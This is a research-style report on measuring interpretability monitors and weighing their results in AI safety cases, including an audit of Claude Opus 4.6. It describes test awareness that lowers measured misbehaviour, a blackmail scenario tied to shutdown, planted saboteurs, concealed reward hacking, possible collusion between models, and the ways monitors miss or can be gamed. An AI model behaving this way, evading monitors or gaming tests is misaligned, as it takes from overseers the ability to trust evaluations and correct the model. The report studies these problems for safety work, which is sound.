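Sharing test cases works best for harmful requests. Whether a request seeks malware depends on its text, so every developer can run the same requests through their own model and compute new activations. A shared collection of model replies is less useful, because another model's replies may be unlike anything the monitored model would write. Lies are even harder to share, since one model may believe a sentence that another believes to be false. A developer who wants to detect hidden goals will have to build most of the test cases for each model,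 which will cost much more than the ranking example assumes.

### When the metric becomes a target

Once developers compete on a published metric, it can stop measuring what it was meant to measure, a problem known as Goodhart's law. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a reply to the DeepMind team's post, calls this an easily overlooked risk throughout its approach. The DeepMind post gives the example of a lie detector that recognises only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now", which could score very well on a benchmark but miss real strategic deception.

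A public test can exaggerate a monitor's recall even if nobody cheats. Suppose a developer builds 100 versions of a monitor, all with a true recall of 80%, and tests them on the same 200 public cases. If their errors are independent, the highest-scoring version will appear to have a recall of about 87%. Versions of one monitor tend to miss the same cases, which would make the exaggeration smaller, but choosing the version with the highest score still favours those that were lucky on the test.

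A hidden test set removes this advantage if the developer can't keep retaking the test. A monitor with a true recall of 85% has about a 2.5% chance, on a single attempt, of passing a test that requires it to catch at least 180 of 200 hidden cases, but a 40% chance of passing at least once in 20 independent attempts. Whoever holds the set should limit the number of attempts, publish how many each developer has used, and replace the cases regularly.

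Keeping test cases secret doesn't help if they test the wrong thing. If every hidden case contains an explicit admission, the flawed lie detector will get a perfect score. The monitored model may also recognise that it is being tested. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0% on Anthropic's existing alignment tests, but Nanda and colleagues explain that the model had become much better at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction for evaluation awareness from its activations, the rate rose to about 8%. A misbehaviour detector evaluated only on such tests might therefore never be tried on the behaviour it was built to catch.

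Rotating the testers helps because new people bring different assumptions about what an attack or a lie looks like. Rotation would suit the claim-based evaluations that monika_j and Hobbhahn propose. Training a monitor to pass a known set of cases is much easier than preparing it for testers who choose how to attack a claim.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names METR, SecureBio and Accenture as outside evaluators and requires evaluators to hold no equity in the company they assess. But even with several evaluators, if they don't rotate and one firm always tests the same monitor, the developer can still learn that firm's testing habits.

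Rotation makes results harder to compare from year to year, since a fall in recall from 90% to 85% could mean that the monitor got worse or that the new testers were better. The developer can tell which by keeping a small fixed set of cases alongside each year's new ones. If recall holds steady on the fixed cases but falls on the new ones, either the new tests are harder or the monitor has been tuned to the old ones.

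### A minimum reporting sheet

Most of these problems are easier to spot when developers report results in a standard form. The sheet below covers one concept monitor in one intended use. A developer who has not measured an item should write "not measured" instead of leaving it out.

| Item | What to report |
|---|---|
| Intended use | The decision, the population of cases, the response to an alert and the cost of each kind of error |
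| Versions | The monitor, the layers it reads, its pooling rule and the exact version of the monitored model |
| Concept | The written definition, and how often independent labellers agreed |
| Test data | Sources, numbers of independent harmful and harmless cases, and the estimated label error |
| Threshold | Its value, and the data used to set it before the test |
| Miss rate | The rate at that threshold, with a 95% interval |
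| False alarm rate | The rate on the service's own traffic, and the resulting alerts per day |
| Precision | The expected share of real alerts, and the base rate behind that figure |
| Misleading cues | Error rates on cases that separate the concept from its usual wording and style |
| Simple baseline | The same error rates for a monitor that reads only the text |
| Coverage | Cases and misses for every harm and context, with empty cells marked "unknown" |
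| Calibration | Predicted and actual shares of harmful exchanges among the high scores |
| Shift | How quickly the checks noticed a deliberate change, and which events trigger a retest |
| Robustness | The attackers' knowledge, access, attempts and hours, and how often they obtained a useful answer |
| Use in training | Whether the monitor's scores influenced the training or selection of the monitored model |
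| Testers | Who ran the tests, who held the hidden cases and how many attempts the developer made |
| Expiry | The date or model update after which the results no longer apply |

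## Using the test results in a safety case

A completed reporting sheet shows how well a monitor works. A safety case sets out the further reasoning needed to conclude that the AI system is safe enough to use. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), the UK nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and other industries, including the car industry and healthcare, have since adopted them.

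### Claims, arguments, evidence and defeaters

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) describes a common notation. A *claim* is a statement about the world, *evidence* is data that supports it, and an *argument* is the reasoning that connects the two. The coverage table for the invented service could support this small piece of a case:

- *Claim.* The monitor raises an alert on at least 90% of malware requests that arrive as single messages.
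- *Evidence.* At the threshold now in use, it caught 388 of 400 such requests in a test.
- *Argument.* The test requests resemble those that users send, and the monitor and model are the tested versions.

A *defeater* is a reason to doubt some part of a safety case. A rebutting defeater contradicts the claim, for example if an outside investigation finds 50 malware requests from last month and the monitor missed 20 of them. An undermining defeater weakens the evidence, for example if the 400 test requests turn out to have been in the training data. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the claim, for example if the test was sound but users have since learned to disguise their requests.

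The developer should explain how it has dealt with each defeater or why it doesn't matter, as *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) recommends. Some defeaters will remain unresolved. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) includes a worked example that lists the possibility that using AI agents will change employees' behaviour unpredictably, but does not treat this as proof that the case fails. Many of the example's other defeaters would be fatal to a case that relied only on the model being unable to do harm, but they matter less in this case because it also relies on oversight and other safeguards.

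Arguments from inability, which claim that a model can't do serious harm, are becoming harder to make. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicted that they would dominate early safety cases and then give way to other arguments as models grew more capable. By the time it released Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic considered its case for ruling out dangerous research autonomy weaker than it had been for any earlier model. Once a model could do serious harm, the developer has to argue that it won't, or that someone would catch it. Interpretability tools might help with either argument, but the two require very different test results.

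### Claims of detection and claims of absence

A safety case can include a claim of detection, that a monitor catches a given share of a particular behaviour in a particular setting, or a claim of absence, that a model lacks a harmful disposition, such as a tendency to sabotage safety research. Tests can measure the share of cases a monitor catches, but a disposition might appear only in situations that no test has included.

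Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims a developer must be able to make about *subversion*, meaning attempts by a model to undermine its developers' control:

1. Training did not encourage subversion.
2. Strong tests suggest that the model has no propensity for it.
3. The model never attempted it during internal deployment.
4. Developers would detect subversive reasoning.

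Only the last claim is about detection, but the third depends on it, because an empty log is weak evidence that no attempt was made if the monitor could not have recognised one.

| Test result | For a claim of detection | For a claim of absence |
|---|---|---|
| Miss rate | Measured for the stated behaviour, at the threshold in use | Measured for every form the disposition might take |
| False alarm rate | Low enough for the monitor to run | Less critical, since investigators can check each alert |
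| Concept checks | The monitor detects the behaviour and not its usual wording | The tool detects the disposition itself, which nobody can label by reading a transcript |
| Coverage | The settings named in the claim | Every setting in which the model might act on the disposition |
| Robustness | Tests against users who adapt | Tests on a model that training may have taught to hide |
| Source of test cases | Labelled examples of the behaviour | Models with a deliberately planted disposition |

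A developer who can't meet the requirements in the right-hand column can make a narrower claim, such as "Researchers spent three weeks looking for a hidden goal with these tools and found none." That claim may well be true, but how strongly it supports the conclusion that no hidden goal exists depends on how often such a search would miss one.

### How much silence is worth

Bayes' rule gives the answer. Let *q* be the probability, before the test, that the model has the disposition, and *M* the tool's miss rate for dispositions of that kind. If the tool never raises a false alarm, then

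probability after silence = *qM* / (*qM* + 1 − *q*).

Suppose *q* is 10%. Among 1,000 such models, 100 would have the disposition and 900 would not. A tool with a 10% miss rate would raise no alert on 10 of the 100 and on all of the 900, so the probability that a model with no alert has the disposition is 10 in 910, or about 1%. With a 50% miss rate, it is 50 in 950, or about 5%. If the tool can't detect this disposition at all, the probability stays at 10%.

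Uncertainty about the miss rate also weakens the evidence. If a developer thinks that miss rates of 10% and 90% are equally likely, a single negative result provides the same evidence as it would with a known miss rate of 50%. Repeating the test may not help much. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the tool cannot detect this kind of disposition, and that otherwise each test has an independent 50% chance of detecting it. After ten negative results, the probability that the model has the disposition is 2.2%. A thousand more would leave it at 2.2%, because nearly all of the remaining probability comes from the case where the tool cannot detect the disposition.

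The miss rate has to be measured on models known to have a disposition, which researchers usually have to plant. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 describes several such exercises. In one, an automated audit identified the problem in 7 of 10 versions of Claude Sonnet 3.5 that had instructions to behave oddly. With ten cases, the 95% interval for the miss rate runs from 11 to 60%, so an audit that found nothing would reduce a 10% prior to somewhere between 1.2 and 6.3%. In another, a person working with an automated agent identified all three saboteurs among five models. That result is still compatible with a true detection rate as low as 37%.

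Both exercises used models weaker than Opus 4.6, and nobody had trained the saboteurs to conceal what they were doing. Anthropic reports that only one of its exercises involved an extensive effort to hide the planted trait. Jordan Taylor of AISI, giving a personal view, writes that researchers can usually find planted goals that the model is aware of, partly by looking inside the model, but warns that today's conditions may be unusually easy. A miss rate measured on planted goals therefore probably understates the miss rate for a goal that arose by itself in a more capable model.

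A harder exercise produced a much higher miss rate. Researchers trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit known flaws in the system that scored its answers and to conceal this motive. Anthropic reports that AI auditors equipped with natural language autoencoders, which describe activations in words, uncovered the motive 12 to 15% of the time without access to the training data. Auditors with other tools succeeded less than 3% of the time. This is an advance for investigators, but a failed investigation would lower a 10% prior probability of a hidden motive only to about 9%. The scoring was strict, since an auditor failed if it noticed the model's odd behaviour but not the motive behind it. In practice, the odd behaviour alone might be enough to delay a release.

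The choice of layer also affected the results. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the output of autoencoders reading a layer two-thirds of the way through the model did not mention the motive, although it often mentioned specific behaviours that followed from it. The lack of any mention at that layer would therefore not have been evidence that the motive was absent.

### Layers that miss the same cases

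Developers often use several tools to check the same model. The combined miss rate of two layers is

(miss rate of the first) × (share of those misses that the second also misses).

If each layer misses 10% and their failures are independent, together they miss 1%. If the second layer misses 80% of what the first missed, together they miss 8%. In both cases, each layer misses 10% when tested alone, so separate tests can't distinguish the two cases. On the invented service, one harmful exchange a day would pass both layers in the first case and eight in the second.

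To find out which applies, a developer has to run both layers on the same cases and look at the ones the first layer missed. A test with 100 harmful cases yields only about ten such misses. If the second layer also misses eight of the ten, the 95% confidence interval for its miss rate on these cases is 49% to 94%. The developer therefore needs to collect more of the first layer's misses deliberately, for example through red teaming.

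Anthropic's safeguards for Opus 4.6 show how similar the layers can be. A classifier built on Claude Opus 4.5 read at least 10% of most employees' prompts to Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and another Claude-based system reviewed new code. Claude models also graded many of the safety tests. Other layers included mandatory human review of code and employees' reports of strange behaviour. Anthropic does not consider any of these measures strong alone, but is reasonably confident in the combination. It acknowledges that it did not test its automatic monitors end to end, so the combined miss rate is unknown.

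The company examined whether its models might cover for one another. Its researchers spent tens of hours reading transcripts, a substantial minority of them chosen without using the models' scores, and did not find many important misses. This is useful evidence, although they read only a handful of transcripts from one of the main sabotage tests. Two models can also make the same mistake without colluding, because similar training can give both the same blind spot.

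### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

A model may behave well in a test only because it recognises the test, even when its written reasoning doesn't mention this. This is a serious undercutting defeater, and Anthropic used natural language autoencoders to examine it before releasing Opus 4.6 in 2026.

In one test, the model learned that an engineer planned to shut it down and was having an affair, which it could use for blackmail. In the example from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, Opus 4.6 did not blackmail the engineer, and its written reasoning did not mention suspecting a test. However, the autoencoder's description of the model's activations included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

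The researchers then measured such awareness across 16 sets of tests. For each transcript, they took 50 random tokens from the model's responses, generated a description for each, and counted the transcript as showing awareness if a grading model found it in any description. Two of the researchers checked 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the grader on 97%. Measured awareness exceeded 5% in ten of the 16 sets, and in seven of those ten the model never expressed suspicion in writing. Measured awareness was 16% for a test of destructive actions while coding and 26% for SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark, but less than 1% for ordinary conversations on claude.ai.

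The method flagged two of 50 internal Claude Code transcripts, both about designing tests. With so small a sample, the true flag rate could be as high as 13%, so a result just above 5% means little. The results of 16% and 26% are harder to dismiss because they exceed that upper limit.

Nobody can observe directly whether a model believes it is in a test, so the researchers changed conditions that should affect the belief:

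- *Steering.* They added a direction associated with being tested to the model's activations, or subtracted it. Measured awareness rose or fell as expected in all six sets of tests they tried.
- *Realism.* They had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 sets to sound more like ordinary requests. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same in every set, though several of the differences were small enough to be chance.

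Each check leaves room for doubt. Steering changes the autoencoder's input numbers, so it could change the description even if the unsteered model had no suspicion. Rewriting removes the style of an exam question, so an autoencoder that detected only that style would also indicate less awareness. Together with the low rate in ordinary conversations, the checks are fairly good evidence that the method detects something real, but they don't establish how often the model was aware. The researchers advise using the measure only to compare tests or conditions, and on the blackmail test it indicated less awareness than the model had expressed in writing.

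Behaviour provides a separate check. Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes Anthropic's finding that suppressing the model's representation of being tested modestly increased some misbehaviour, particularly cooperation with misuse. The model may therefore be somewhat less safe in real use than in tests. Anthropic offers another explanation, that suspecting a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse. If so, that suspicion would also protect real users.

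Other findings from the audit had firmer support. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The autoencoder's descriptions suggested that the model had inferred, on very little evidence, that the user was really a speaker of that language. This led the researchers to search for faulty training examples, and they found some that paired translated English prompts with untranslated replies. In another case, a rigged tool returned 492 for a sum that equaled 491, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 beforehand, and an attribution graph, which estimates how internal features influence an output, supported this.

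Corroboration matters because the descriptions often contain false details. When the researchers checked statements about the input text, a substantial share were wrong, and the error rate did not fall with training. Statements were more reliable when they described general themes rather than details, or when they recurred across several tokens. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) gives a reason to expect such errors. Training rewards a description only for allowing the activation to be rebuilt, so the description has to identify the activation but need not explain it correctly.

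A better reconstruction score doesn't guarantee a better auditing tool. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) reports that performance on every test improved early in training, but that extended training could reduce performance on some auditing tasks. The paper's modified autoencoders made fewer false claims. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026), changing the training signal also limited the growth of false claims. These results are encouraging for future audits, but an auditor still can't accept a statement about a model's reasoning just because it reads well.

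### Outside testers and their access

A developer should run the first tests because it knows its own system best. But it also has a product to release, so someone else should check the results that the safety case depends on most. *Position: Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (2026) calls a safety claim *fragile* if an independent party can't reproduce the check under comparable conditions, or if the evidence doesn't support the claim. By that definition, a probe's published miss rate on a closed model is fragile until an outsider has tested the probe.

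Evaluators' independence depends on the terms of their work as well as their separation from the developer. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, calls for evaluators to control what they publish, have no other significant business with the developer and accept no payment that depends on their findings. It also calls for developers to use several organisations and let them disclose their disagreements.

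The access that outside assessors need depends on the claim:

| What the assessor checks | Access needed |
|---|---|
| The miss rate on the assessor's own hidden cases | The ability to submit text to the deployed model and see the monitor's scores |
| The false alarm rate on real traffic | Alert counts and a random sample of exchanges, with privacy protections |
| Whether the monitor runs everywhere the developer claims | Deployment records and source code |
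| Whether training rewarded low monitor scores | Training records and earlier versions of the model |
| Whether the tool finds a planted disposition | Activations, and permission to fine-tune copies of the model |

Only the first row is possible through an ordinary interface, and even that requires the developer to expose the scores. Apollo Research's *All Governances Papers* argues that evaluators need access to a model's internals to counter test awareness, whether or not the model expresses it. In Apollo's own tests, Argon, a Google model, misbehaved less than its predecessors but mentioned being tested much more often, which made Apollo less confident that the improvement was real.

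Time is another limit. Apollo Research had three days with a near-final version of GPT-6 Astra and could read the model's reasoning on only two of them. Its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds that a test just before release comes too late for some risks, because a model can do damage inside the company long before then.

Developers have begun to offer outside evaluators more access. Anthropic announced in October 2026 that it had started giving a team from METR employee-like access. OpenAI's arrangement is narrower, with six people from Apollo spending four months studying training, tests and internal deployment within agreed limits, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes OpenAI's choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls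 short of the employee-level access its chief executive had promised. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that outside researchers warned the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definite finding.

OpenAI has agreed that Apollo may explain these limits publicly. This helps a safety case because readers can judge the statement "the assessors found no subversion" only if they know where the assessors could look. The same applies when a tool detects nothing.

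### Supporting evidence or deciding evidence?

The best reason to use interpretability now is that it has already found problems that other methods missed or left unexplained, including unspoken test awareness and the faulty training examples. Leaving it out also weakens a safety case. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) finds that the evidence did not yet support Google DeepMind's conclusion that its models lacked the skills to scheme as strongly as DeepMind had stated it. One criticism is that DeepMind tested only outward behaviour and did not use interpretability to examine the models' internal states. The review notes that systems capable of severe harm typically must be shown to have failure probabilities of around one in a billion, which no known method can do by testing outward behaviour alone. Adding the interpretability tools described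 here would not be enough either, because their miss rates are often above 10%.

The argument against letting a conclusion depend on these tools is that nobody knows how often they miss a disposition that arose naturally in a frontier model. Interpretability researchers spent several person-weeks examining Anthropic's Opus 4.6, and the company thinks it likely, though not certain, that they would have caught a harmful goal active in many contexts. It does not think this likely for a goal that appears only in contexts they didn't study. Anthropic therefore combines this work with evidence from training, earlier models, behavioural tests and safeguards, and concludes that the risk of sabotage leading to catastrophe is "very low but not negligible".

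Positive findings deserve more weight than negative ones. Suppose a tool detects a planted disposition 13% of the time and raises a false alarm on 1% of harmless models. If the prior probability that a model has the disposition is 10%, an alert raises it to 59%, while the absence of an alert lowers it only to 8.9%. An alert from this weak tool can justify delaying a release while investigators check it, but the absence of one is almost no reason to go ahead. The 1% false alarm rate is invented, and a developer would have to measure the real rate. If it were 10%, an alert would raise the probability only to about 13%.

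A developer can find out how much a safety case depends on interpretability by removing every interpretability result and checking how well the remaining evidence supports each conclusion. In Anthropic's safety case, this would most weaken the conclusion that the model's awareness of being tested did not stop the company from learning about important alignment problems. Anthropic bases this conclusion on improved tests, interpretability and the model's behaviour in pilot deployments. Without interpretability, the tests and pilots would have to support it alone, and the pilots could reveal only problems that arose in them and that someone noticed.
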